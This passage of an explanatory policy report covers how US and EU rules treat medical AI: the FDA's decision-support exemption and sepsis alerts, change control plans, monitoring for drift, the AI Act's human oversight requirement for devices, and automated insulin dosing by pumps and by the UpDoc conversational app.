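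The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still thinks such software fails the third condition, but it no longer intends to enforce device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency does not define "clinically appropriate". One of the FDA's examples is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test.

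The FDA also removed most of its discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions from the third condition. According to National Law Review, it now considers urgency and the degree of automation under the fourth condition, when judging whether a professional has a real chance to review the basis for the advice. In the heart example, the program would still be a regulated device if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. By that reasoning, a sepsis alert that gives a few hours' warning also seems to be a regulated device, although the guidance is not binding and the FDA judges each product separately.

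Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* notes that the FDA loosened positions it had defended a year earlier, when it rejected a petition challenging them. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the revision is not a fundamental deregulation because most existing policies remain. For sepsis alerts, Covington's reading seems more accurate.

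### Should a clinician's presence decide what the FDA reviews?

There is a good case for the exemption. Doctors have long used textbooks and calculators that no regulator approved, and a professional who can follow the reasoning behind a suggestion can reject a bad one. Review also takes time, which could delay improvements like Epic's second version. Requiring review might not have stopped the first version, because Epic's own tests at sites it chose gave respectable results.

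The case for the exemption relies on clinicians being able to review the basis for an alert, but in the Michigan data 1,709 patients with sepsis never triggered one, so clinicians had nothing to review. Supporters of the exemption can answer that these patients still received ordinary care and were no worse off than without the software. That is true only if staff do not take the absence of an alert as reassurance, which is hard to assume given automation bias.

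Reviewing the reasons for individual alerts would not have revealed the model's weakness either. A nurse might see that a high score came from a fast pulse and a fever, and agree that both are worrying, but could not tell from this that the model missed two-thirds of cases. Researchers found that only by analysing 38,455 hospitalisations. The legal test also concerns what the maker intends, so a hospital whose nurses have a few seconds for each alert can use the same exempt product as one with a dedicated sepsis team.

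When a clinician can check the advice, it is reasonable to ask the maker for less evidence about each recommendation, but that check is a poor substitute for evidence about overall performance. A lighter rule could require makers to publish results from several outside hospitals and require each hospital to run a silent test before turning the alerts on. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend local testing, but the exemption does not require it.

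### How a predetermined change control plan works

If a sepsis alert is a regulated device, retraining it for each hospital could require repeated FDA submissions, because manufacturers ordinarily need a new one for every significant change. A predetermined change control plan lets them get a set of future changes approved in advance, as part of the device's marketing submission. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of a plan: a description of the planned modifications, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

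Imagine a company that sells an authorised sepsis alert and wants to retrain it once a year on each hospital's recent patients.

In its list of planned modifications, the company writes that it may update the model's weights and reset the alert threshold. It may not add new inputs, extend the model to children or change the intended use. Clinicians and engineers have to foresee which changes will be useful, and the FDA has to agree that those changes are safe to make without another review.

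The company promises to test each retrained model on 20,000 later hospital stays not used for training, about 800 of them involving sepsis. Doctors agree in advance on what counts as a sepsis case. The new model may go live only if it catches at least as many cases as the old one, raises no more false alarms, and loses no more than five percentage points of sensitivity in any listed group of patients.

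*Impact assessment.* The company describes what could go wrong and how it would limit the harm. For instance, a lower threshold might overwhelm the nurses, so the plan caps the number of alerts per ward and lets the hospital restore the old version.

A year later the company runs the test:

| | Old model | Retrained model | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases caught, out of 800 | 480 (60%) | 520 (65%) | Yes |
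| False alarms among 19,200 other patients | 2,400 | 2,100 | Yes |
| Cases caught among 100 cancer patients with sepsis | 55 | 47 | No |

The retrained model is better overall but fails because it misses more cancer patients, so the company cannot release it under the plan. The company can retrain the model and test it again on fresh data, or ask the FDA to review this version separately.

People decided how much harm was acceptable before anyone knew the results, and the test only checked the results against those limits. That protects patients from a company that wants to excuse a disappointing number. But any mistake in the rules repeats with every update. With only 100 cancer patients, a difference of eight could easily be chance, so the company should have planned a larger sample for that group. Someone must also limit the number of attempts, because a company that retests often enough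 will eventually pass by luck.

An alert can also distort the labels used to test it. Sepsis-3 identifies a suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, that patient meets the definition of sepsis and the alert counts as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues warn that this could have inflated their results, although sepsis rates did not rise after the hospitals switched models. If a change plan takes its test labels from live records, doctors would need to re-check at least a sample of those labels.

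### Watching a model after release

Sepsis alerts at 24 US hospitals rose sharply when the COVID-19 pandemic began, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. A sudden rise like this is a reason for staff to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the model has become less accurate or the patients are sicker.

Measures of accuracy are also hard to interpret once people act on the alerts. Suppose a model flags 200 patients, 50 of whom would develop organ failure without early treatment. Its positive predictive value is 25%. If staff treat them early and prevent 20 of those cases, the records show only 30 cases among the 200, or 15%, so the model looks worse because its alerts worked. Retraining on these records would make the model itself worse, because they label the 20 rescued patients as low risk.

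*Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends studying the effect of the whole alert procedure, ideally by randomising who gets it. A hospital that cannot randomise can introduce the alert in stages, or compare patients who score just above the threshold with those just below. These two groups are nearly alike, so a difference in their outcomes probably comes from the alert.

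Hospitals can also track how often clinicians override the software, but the rate is hard to interpret. If only 12% of flagged patients have sepsis, clinicians who judged every case correctly would override 88% of the alerts. A fall in the override rate could mean that the alerts have improved or that tired staff have started ordering antibiotics by default. Poursoltan and colleagues similarly note that agreement with the software may reflect good judgement or too much trust. To tell the difference, experts have to review a sample of the cases.

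The FDA has not settled who should do this work or how often. On 30 September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including the metrics, the data sources and the signs that should trigger a reassessment. Medical Device Network (2025) reports that the agency asked because makers mostly test these devices on past data, and such tests are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. Comments closed on 1 December. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) stresses that the request created no new requirements.

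Mass General Brigham's evaluation shows the effort involved. Its staff matched the model's inputs to their own records, trained it on about 250,000 encounters, checked 35 patient records by hand to confirm the sepsis definitions, and calculated the AUC each week for almost six months. They found no drift. But the group had about 240 sepsis cases a week, while its two smallest hospitals together had about four. A small hospital on its own could monitor the model for months without being able to tell drift from chance, so someone with data from many hospitals, most obviously the maker, would have to monitor it.

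## The European Union's human oversight requirement for medical AI

In the United States, the FDA's exemption for decision support depends partly on whether a professional can check the basis for a recommendation. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, instead obliges makers of "high-risk" AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. This requirement, in Article 14, covers most AI medical devices but will not apply to them until 2 August 2028, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

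### How a medical device becomes high-risk AI

The AI Act relies on two older laws to classify medical devices by risk, rather than setting its own scale. These are the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and a parallel regulation for laboratory tests. The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Makers can usually sell class I devices on their own responsibility. For the higher classes, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a national authority) must assess the maker first.

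Guidance document 2025-6 from the Medical Device Coordination Group of the EU member states (MDCG, 2025) classifies an AI device as high-risk if the AI is itself a medical device or a safety component of one, and if the device needs a notified body's assessment.

| Kind of device | Notified body needed? | High-risk AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Class I, not sterile, measuring or reusable surgical | No | No |
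| Class I, sterile, measuring or reusable surgical | Yes | Yes |
| Class IIa, IIb or III | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory test in class B, C or D | Yes | Yes |
| Made and used within one health institution | No | No |

Most AI medical devices are in MDR class IIa or above, so most are high-risk under the AI Act. High-risk status does not move a device into a higher MDR class.

As the last row shows, Article 14 does not apply to a program that a hospital writes for its own patients if the program meets the MDR's conditions for in-house devices. But the same program could be high-risk AI if a company sold it. MDCG acknowledges that in-house devices carry risks and promises further guidance on them.

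### What Article 14 requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, human oversight is meant to prevent or limit the risks that remain after the maker has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. Oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The maker can build safeguards into the product, specify safeguards for the hospital to carry out, or do both, but must plan them before selling the product.

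The article then lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong. For example, a radiologist would need to know if the maker had never tested a tool on children.

Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. The experiment with trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that this is the weakest of the five provisions. Article 14 does not mention the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice, which was the bigger problem in the Kenyan trial.

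The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, using the tools available. If a program gives a 30% probability of bleeding, a radiologist needs to know whether about 30 of every 100 patients with that score have a bleed, and whether that holds at their own hospital.

In any particular situation, overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversing can be the hardest of these, because a doctor cannot take back a drug that a pump has already delivered.

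Finally, they must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar control that halts it in a safe state. This is easy for a program that reads scans, because staff can go back to reading them without it, but much harder for a machine that is in the middle of treating someone.

All five provisions require the maker to enable oversight. None sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a maker cannot tell from the text whether a particular design is good enough.

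### What hospitals must do

The AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system its deployer. For most medical devices, this is the hospital or clinic, not the individual doctor. Article 26, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires deployers to follow the maker's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior doctor who has to justify every override to the head of department may have the competence but not the authority, and a radiologist with a few seconds for each scan arguably lacks the support.

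Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* adds that deployers who control the input data must make sure it is relevant and representative. Agent Liability EU, a commentary website, lists procedures for monitoring the system, logging incidents, keeping records and notifying people affected. MDCG notes that deployers must inform the manufacturer of relevant findings, which gives it some of the data it needs for monitoring.

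A patient who uses a device at home for personal purposes is not a deployer, so these duties do not apply to them. Human oversight then depends more on how the maker designs the device.

The Omnibus weakened the related duty to train staff. Makers and deployers originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support it, but are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level.

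### What the device regulations already required

The MDR already requires makers to reduce the risk of user error, taking users' knowledge into account, and to tell users about any special training they need. Makers must also manage risks throughout a device's life, produce clinical evidence and monitor the device after release. They must reduce risks through safe design first, then alarms, then warnings. MDCG suggests treating human oversight as one of these risk controls.

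Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* points out that the MDR has no explicit human oversight requirement. A manufacturer could satisfy the MDR with a clear screen and good instructions, without showing that a clinician can override or stop the software. The AI Act adds an explicit oversight requirement and, in Article 26, makes hospitals responsible for appointing a suitable overseer.

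### A brain-scan tool under the two laws

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a tool for emergency head scans. The AI looks for bleeding in the brain, highlights suspicious areas and gives a probability. A radiologist or emergency clinician reviews the result and decides what to do. In the background, a senior radiologist audits decisions and a clinical safety officer watches for drift.

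If the tool also moved scans with suspected bleeding to the front of the queue, it would almost certainly be in class IIa or higher, and therefore high-risk AI. No official text specifies exactly what its maker must build, but the following measures would be one reasonable way to comply.

| Overseers must be able to | The maker builds | The hospital organises | What would probably fail |
|---|---|---|---|
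| Understand limits | Instructions that list the patients and scanners tested, and the kinds of bleed the tool misses | Training before first use and regular checks of accuracy | One overall accuracy figure in a brochure |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A setting that hides the marks until the radiologist has read the scan | Enough time per scan, and test cases with known errors | A warning on page 40 of the manual |
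| Interpret the output | An explanation of what the probability means | A senior colleague to ask about unclear cases | A red flag with no explanation |
| Override it | A way to reject a finding and change a scan's place in the queue | Authority to disagree without asking permission | An alert that starts treatment before anyone can reject it |
| Stop it | A switch that restores the normal queue | A plan for working without the tool, including at night | A tool that only the IT department can switch off, in office hours |

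A tool that orders the queue of scans can do harm even if a radiologist reads every one. Suppose 40 scans are waiting and each takes three minutes to read. If the tool misses a bleed and puts that scan last, the patient waits almost two hours, compared with about one hour on average if the order were random. The radiologist finds the bleed and overrides the tool only after that delay. To prevent this, overseers would need to see which scans the tool has moved back, or the maker could limit how long any scan can wait.

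A notified body would assess the maker's design but not the hospital's staffing, and it may not look closely at the design. For devices in classes IIa and IIb, notified bodies check the technical documentation of a representative sample, and MDCG confirms that this also holds for high-risk AI. A tool left out of the sample could therefore get its certificate without anyone outside the company reading its oversight plan.

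If a maker builds its tool on another company's general-purpose model, the two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. A maker that turns another company's finished AI system into a medical device has less protection, because the original provider must cooperate unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one.

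### Standards that do not exist yet

Makers usually show that they comply with EU product law by following harmonised standards, detailed technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a maker follows one, the law presumes that the product meets the corresponding requirement. Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues (2026) report in *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* that no harmonised standards exist for AI medical devices and that some companies use FDA guidance to work through the European process.

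Until standards exist, each maker must persuade its notified body that its version of oversight is effective, and notified bodies may disagree with one another. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act together with product laws such as the MDR. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to combine the two sets of requirements.

### Does Article 14 allow autonomous devices?

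If a person has to review each case, an autonomous device like the American eye-screening software would be illegal in the EU once the rules apply. The text gives this reading some support. People must be able to oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use" and override them "in any particular situation", which they cannot do if they never see the result. Agent Liability EU reads Article 14 as requiring that oversight be possible during operation, "not only after the fact", so that people can step in before harm occurs. That interpretation would not require a review of every case, but it would rule out a system that people only audit later.

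Most of Article 14's wording fits a looser reading better. Overseers must be able to override an output, but this does not mean they must examine every one. Oversight must also be proportionate to the system's autonomy, which would make little sense if only systems that advise a person were lawful. Finally, the article requires people to confirm individual results only when a system remotely identifies people by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must then normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 never states a general requirement that one person confirm each result, though one could argue that this rule assumes it and adds a second person.

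Oversight could then be partly periodic or retrospective. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of human oversight: a radiologist who corrects a single report, a developer who watches for drift across many cases and retrains the model, and a compliance officer who enforces the rules. But they recommend combining these layers, so their framework does not support replacing supervision during use with an annual audit.

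The most convincing interpretation is that Article 14 permits an autonomous device if someone can intervene while it is running. In an eye-screening clinic, a nurse could refuse to use the software on a patient who already has retinopathy, refer someone with worrying symptoms despite a negative result, and switch the software off if it starts rejecting most photographs. An eye specialist elsewhere could recheck a sample of the negative results every week. No specialist would review each case, yet the clinic would have all five abilities that Article 14 lists. If the only oversight were a yearly audit, a faulty device could run for months before anyone could stop it.

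This argument is weakest on the nurse's competence. Article 26 requires a competent overseer, and a nurse cannot judge whether the software has read a retina correctly. The clinic would have to argue that overseeing the software is a different skill from reading retinas. That seems right for the nurse's own tasks, but it makes the specialist's sample more important.

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) does not directly address whether a clinician must approve a device's output. Its guidance is also not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the law means. A cautious manufacturer may therefore require a clinician's approval, although for a very accurate device this can add more errors than it removes.

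### When a person's intervention makes a device less safe

Interrupting a surgical robot can itself injure the patient. If a robot is inserting a needle into the retina, for example, stopping at the wrong moment could leave the needle in the tissue while the eye moves. The surgeon could also react too late. The retina is about a quarter of a millimetre thick, so a needle moving at one millimetre per second would travel its full thickness if the surgeon took a quarter of a second to react to an error. A robot that tracks the eye and withdraws by itself might be safer than one that waits for a person.

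MDCG advises that the software of a highly autonomous surgical device should not allow human intervention in critical parts of an operation if intervening would put the patient at risk. Article 14 can accommodate this because the halt it requires must be "in a safe state" but need not be instant. The surgeon could still decide whether to use the robot, approve the plan, and stop the operation between steps.

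The maker decides which parts of an operation are critical, as part of its risk assessment, and has a commercial reason to define them broadly. Locking the surgeon out for two seconds is easier to justify than doing so for ten minutes. The notified body should ask for evidence that intervening in each locked step does more harm than good, perhaps from simulated operations in which surgeons try to take over. Otherwise, makers could cite safety to justify a device that nobody can control.

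### The new dates and who escapes them

The requirement was originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Omnibus, which became law in July 2026, postponed it by a year, mainly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready.

If a maker has sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model under the old rules as long as the design does not change significantly. A company that launches the brain-scan tool in June 2028 could still be selling it in 2035 without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. These may include devices for public hospitals. In 2025, MDCG had read the original Act more strictly, as covering every unit sold after the deadline.

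Makers therefore have a reason to launch before August 2028 and avoid changing the design afterwards. This is a poor incentive for AI, since a model whose performance drifts may need retraining.

### The dispute over double regulation

The MDR is also under revision. In December 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would have largely removed medical devices from the AI Act, but legislators did not adopt this change in the Omnibus. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026), the May 2026 compromise exempted machinery from direct application of the AI Act but gave medical devices only a limited mechanism for avoiding overlap.

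Under that mechanism, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which of the AI Act's requirements it will limit because product law gives equal or better protection. The list of requirements it may limit includes Article 14 but not the hospital's duties under Article 26. The MDR has no human oversight requirement of its own, so the Commission would find it hard to show that the MDR gives equal protection.

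The larger question is still open because Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on a revised MDR. caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the European Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the revision on 3 December 2026. The committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both the AI Act and the MDR, and asks the Commission to write rules adapted to AI devices. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices.

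Supporters of an exit argue that having to follow two laws makes devices slower and more expensive to develop without making them safer. Of the 70 academic articles that Semedo and colleagues reviewed, all from before the Omnibus, 62 described problems with the regulatory framework, including differences between the MDR and the AI Act on risk management and monitoring. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports similar calls from speakers at a conference for regulatory professionals in Barcelona.

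Opponents include Germany's TÜV association, whose members test and certify products and so have a commercial interest in the rules. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), it warned in September against using the MDR reform to take medical devices out of the AI Act. The Omnibus's preamble supports that side, stating that the AI Act adds protection against risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, without duplicating product law. MDCG also confirms that makers can use one set of technical documentation for both laws.

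The complaint about duplication is convincing for risk management and monitoring, where manufacturers face two overlapping sets of rules. It is much weaker for human oversight, which the MDR does not explicitly require. If medical devices were removed from the AI Act, legislators would need to add an equivalent of Article 14 to device law, as they have told the Commission to do for machinery, and set out hospitals' duties elsewhere.

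Some devices could also fall outside Article 14 while remaining under the AI Act. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) notes that the December 2025 proposal would lower the risk class of some software. A program that dropped from class IIa to class I would generally no longer need assessment by a notified body. It would then no longer be high-risk AI, and the Act would not require its maker or the hospital to provide for human oversight.

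## Insulin dosing by pump algorithm and by language model

An automated insulin pump adjusts its wearer's dose every few minutes, often while they are asleep, and nobody can reverse a dose once the pump has given it. Doctors and regulators have accepted this for years. UpDoc, a newer product, automates the same decision at a slower pace by talking to patients.

Insulin lowers blood glucose. People with type 1 diabetes produce almost none, so they have to take all the insulin they need. People with type 2 diabetes respond poorly to insulin, and only some need injections. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can make a person lose consciousness. Too little damages blood vessels and nerves over the years. In type 1 diabetes, a complete lack of insulin can also cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, within hours. The right dose changes with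 food, exercise and illness.

### A dose decision every five minutes

An automated system has a sensor, a controller and a pump. The sensor sits under the skin and estimates glucose about every five minutes. The controller, a program that often runs on the pump, uses the readings to set the dose, and the pump delivers it through a thin tube called a cannula. The controller then adjusts later doses based on how glucose responds.

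Control-IQ, the controller in pumps made by Tandem Diabetes, predicts the wearer's glucose 30 minutes ahead. In its standard setting, it acts on the prediction like this:

| Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | What the pump does |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stops the background insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces the background insulin |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keeps to the preset rate |
| Above 160 | Increases the background insulin |
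| Above 180 | Can also give a correction dose, at most once an hour |

The pump gives only 60% of the correction dose calculated from the wearer's settings, and it limits the background rate. If the sensor sends no readings for about 20 minutes, the pump returns to the preset rate. A clinician chose that rate, so when the automation fails, the patient gets the treatment an ordinary pump would give.

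Insulin delivered under the skin acts more slowly than a meal raises glucose, so wearers still enter the carbohydrates they are about to eat and confirm the dose. They also change the cannula every few days and respond to alarms. The clinician chooses the starting settings and reviews the records at appointments.

Clinicians could not approve every adjustment a pump algorithm makes. A sensor that reports every five minutes gives 288 readings a day, so a clinic with 500 pump users would receive 144,000 a day, or 100 a minute. An approval that came an hour late would be based on an out-of-date reading. The clinician would also see the same numbers as the algorithm and have little to add without phoning the patient.

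The main evidence for Control-IQ is a six-month American trial that Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. They randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 14 to 71, to the automated system or to a pump and sensor without the automation. The share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% with automation and remained at 59% without it. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 14), or about 2.6 hours a day. Time below 70 mg/dL, the threshold for hypoglycaemia, also fell slightly with automation. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, and one person in the automated group had ketoacidosis. Both groups wore a sensor and a pump, so the difference is good evidence that the automation itself helped, though the participants knew which system they had.

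### When the hardware fails

The recent recalls concern the tube and the alarms, not the dosing calculation. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that Tandem recalled some of its Mobi pumps because they could falsely detect a blockage. The pump then stops delivering insulin until the wearer acknowledges the alarm and restarts it. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the fault. The FDA put the recall in its most serious category.

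Fierce Biotech's *Insulet issues voluntary correction for Omnipod devices in leaky insulin fault* describes a problem at another maker. Some Omnipod pumps, which stick to the skin, had a small tear in the cannula, so insulin could leak out before it reached the body. The correction covered about 7 million pods, around 60% of which had already been used or had expired. Insulet knew of 24 serious adverse events and no deaths.

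A controller that receives only glucose readings cannot tell a leak from a large meal. It would presumably respond to the rising level by ordering more insulin, some of which would also leak. The Tandem fault is a harder case for human oversight, because the pump did hand control to a person. Stopping is the safe response to a low glucose reading, but someone with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin for long, and a wearer who sleeps through the alarm can't take over. It is also hard to estimate the rate of harm from the number of injuries without knowing how many pumps were in use.

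Asking the patient to approve every dose also has drawbacks. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review, describes a trial of a program that learned from past meals and suggested doses to people with type 1 diabetes who inject insulin. Participants accepted 78.7% of its suggestions, compared with 93.5% of those from a non-adaptive calculator, and they reduced the suggested dose more often. Glucose control was no better with the adaptive program. With only 33 participants in the analysis, the trial can't show whether the rejected suggestions were good.

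### What UpDoc does and what the clinician sets

UpDoc is a phone app for adults with type 2 diabetes. The FDA (2025) cleared it as a drug dose calculator on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the application. Clearance means that the agency found UpDoc substantially equivalent to a product already on the market, in this case d-Nav, an insulin calculator into which patients type their glucose readings.

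The clinician decides most of the treatment in advance through a web portal, choosing the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target, the rule for adjusting the dose, and what should happen if glucose is too low or too high. Patients then report their glucose, meals, symptoms and injections by voice, chat or keypad. The app can also take glucose readings directly from a connected meter or sensor.

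The FDA describes two separate programs behind the app. The Conversation Service, also called the UpDoc Agent, talks with the patient. The Clinical Service does the clinical work, and the dose follows "solely" from the clinician's protocol. Unless the clinician specifies otherwise, each change is at most 20% up or down. The dose can increase every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. It can decrease daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician.

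UpDoc doesn't diagnose symptoms. If a patient reports a symptom that the protocol covers, UpDoc follows the protocol, which may change the dose. For any other symptom, it locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

Suppose a clinician prescribes 20 units of insulin at bedtime, with a morning glucose target of 80 to 130 mg/dL. The rule is to raise the dose by 10% if the average of three morning readings is above the target. A patient reports 150, 160 and 155. The average is 155, so the new dose is 22 units. The wording of the conversation doesn't affect the dose, as long as the software has recorded the three readings correctly.

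Suppose the true readings are 115, 115 and 120, but the software twice transcribes "one fifteen" as "one fifty". The recorded average is 140 instead of about 117, and the patient gets an unneeded increase. Two extra units would probably do little harm, but the limit on each change does not prevent repeated mistakes. Four wrong increases of 20% would double the dose in as little as 12 days, unless low readings, symptoms or the clinician's maximum dose stopped them first.

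Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) likewise argues that the main danger of this kind of design is that the language model extracts the wrong facts from a conversation, more than that it invents a dose. Symptoms are harder to extract than numbers, and the lock works only if the software recognises a remark like "I've been a bit foggy since lunch" as a symptom.

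### Whether UpDoc counts as generative AI

On 25 June 2026, UpDoc (2026) called its product the first FDA-cleared software to use patient-facing large language models. But MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, and a government spokesperson told the outlet that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. The article also quotes UpDoc's chief executive but does not mention the conflict.

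Neither the clearance summary nor the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a language model or AI. Both treat the conversation as a way of entering data. Innolitics cites 2024 press reports that UpDoc used several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM, and an UpDoc patent in which a language model works through set questions and fills in set fields. In June, Innolitics warned that the announcement might refer to a clearance later than the December one, but by August it was treating the December clearance as covering a language-model function. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* also treats the announced clearance and the December one as the same, and says that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm sets the dose.

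The most likely explanation is that the company and the government are counting different things. UpDoc counts any cleared product that contains a language model. The spokesperson probably counted only devices whose authorised medical function is generative, and UpDoc's authorised function is to calculate a dose by fixed rules. Alternatively, the version the FDA reviewed may not have included the language model, or the spokesperson may have been mistaken. In each case, the clearance is not evidence that the FDA has accepted a language model's judgement about insulin.

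UpDoc has an approved change plan that covers default settings, additional insulins, dosing options, the interface and new ways to enter data. Every change must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose. No category mentions replacing the language model, although a supplier may update or retire it. The company would have to decide for itself whether a new model needs another submission.

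### Trials of the dosing rule and the conversation

The FDA required no clinical trial of UpDoc. The company tested the software and its security, and studied whether patients and clinicians could use it without dangerous errors. The agency relied on UpDoc's similarity to d-Nav for the rest.

The closest clinical evidence predates the company. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) tested a voice assistant on an Amazon smart speaker at four Stanford primary-care clinics. Basal insulin is the long-acting kind, injected once or twice a day. The 32 patients had poorly controlled type 2 diabetes, and half used the assistant for eight weeks. Each patient's clinician chose the starting dose, target and adjustment rule, and the patient checked in daily for about two minutes.

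| Outcome over eight weeks | Voice assistant | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the optimal dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Patients who reached the glucose target | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Dose changes per patient | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Insulin adherence, from patients' logs | 83% | 50% |
| Episodes of non-severe hypoglycaemia | 11 | 10 |

Both groups averaged 1.3 clinic visits per patient. The assistant responded to all 11 episodes of hypoglycaemia by lowering the dose, and no patient in either group had a severe episode.

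These effects are large for such a small trial, partly because the control group's average glucose rose during the study. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the benefit. Most of the data were self-reported, so patients who skipped their insulin couldn't be distinguished from those who took it but didn't log it. The researchers also didn't compare the assistant with an app that used the same rule without a voice. More frequent dose changes probably account for most of the gain.

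The assistant used fixed rules rather than a language model, and it asked patients short, predictable questions. Sharif Vakili, a co-author who now runs UpDoc, told Healthcare Innovation in *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?* that the assistant was a research system the founders had worked on, not UpDoc itself. The trial supports having software apply a clinician's protocol, but it can't show how reliably a language model turns free conversation into data.

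Two later trials also support the dosing half of the design. In a University of Virginia trial of 30 people with type 2 diabetes, half received weekly dose recommendations from an algorithm that used a continuous glucose sensor. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Algorithm That Recommends Insulin Dose Adjustments Shows Promise* (2026) reports that this group's time in a safe glucose range rose from 54.1% to 75.3%, compared with a rise from 50.2% to 55.3% among those who monitored themselves. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025) compared software with senior physicians in 149 hospital patients over five days. According to epocrates, patients spent 76.4% of the time in range when the software set the dose and 73.6% when a physician did, enough to show that the software was not meaningfully worse. Hospitals have nurses to notice trouble, so the result may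 not hold at home.

### What the pump has and the conversation lacks

The human work falls at different points for the two products.

| Stage | Automated pump | UpDoc |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers set the glucose thresholds and dose limits | Engineers build the software, and each clinician chooses the rule and maximum dose |
| Data labelling | Laboratory glucose measurements check the sensor | The FDA's summaries describe none |
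| Testing | Randomised trial with patients | Software, security and usability tests, with no clinical trial |
| Use | The wearer announces meals and answers alarms | The patient reports data and injects the dose |
| Monitoring | The wearer all day, the clinician at visits, the maker through complaints | The clinician through the portal, with a review after repeated decreases |

A pump can work without a clinician's approval because it measures the glucose it controls, detects the effect of its dose within hours, and can change the dose only within limits. UpDoc is most like a pump in having limits. Its protocol restricts how often and how far the dose can change, and its software stops when it encounters a symptom it has no rule for. A patient can also decline to inject if an instruction seems odd, which a sleeping pump wearer cannot do.

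A language model gets glucose readings directly, as a pump algorithm does, only if they come from a connected device. If patients report their readings aloud, they may misremember them or the software may mishear them. The model also has to rely mostly on patients' reports of their injections, and a missed injection can make the dose look too low even when a good sensor measures the glucose.

Feedback is much slower with the language model, since the dose changes every few days rather than every few minutes. A mistake can go unnoticed for longer, but a person also has time to catch it. At the rate in the Stanford trial, 500 patients would need about 65 dose changes a day, which a nurse could check in perhaps an hour or two. Vakili says that physicians are still double-checking the system in its first deployments. Comparing a sample of recordings with the numbers the software stored would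 be a better use of their time than recalculating doses from a rule the clinician chose, because the language model can go wrong when it turns speech into numbers.

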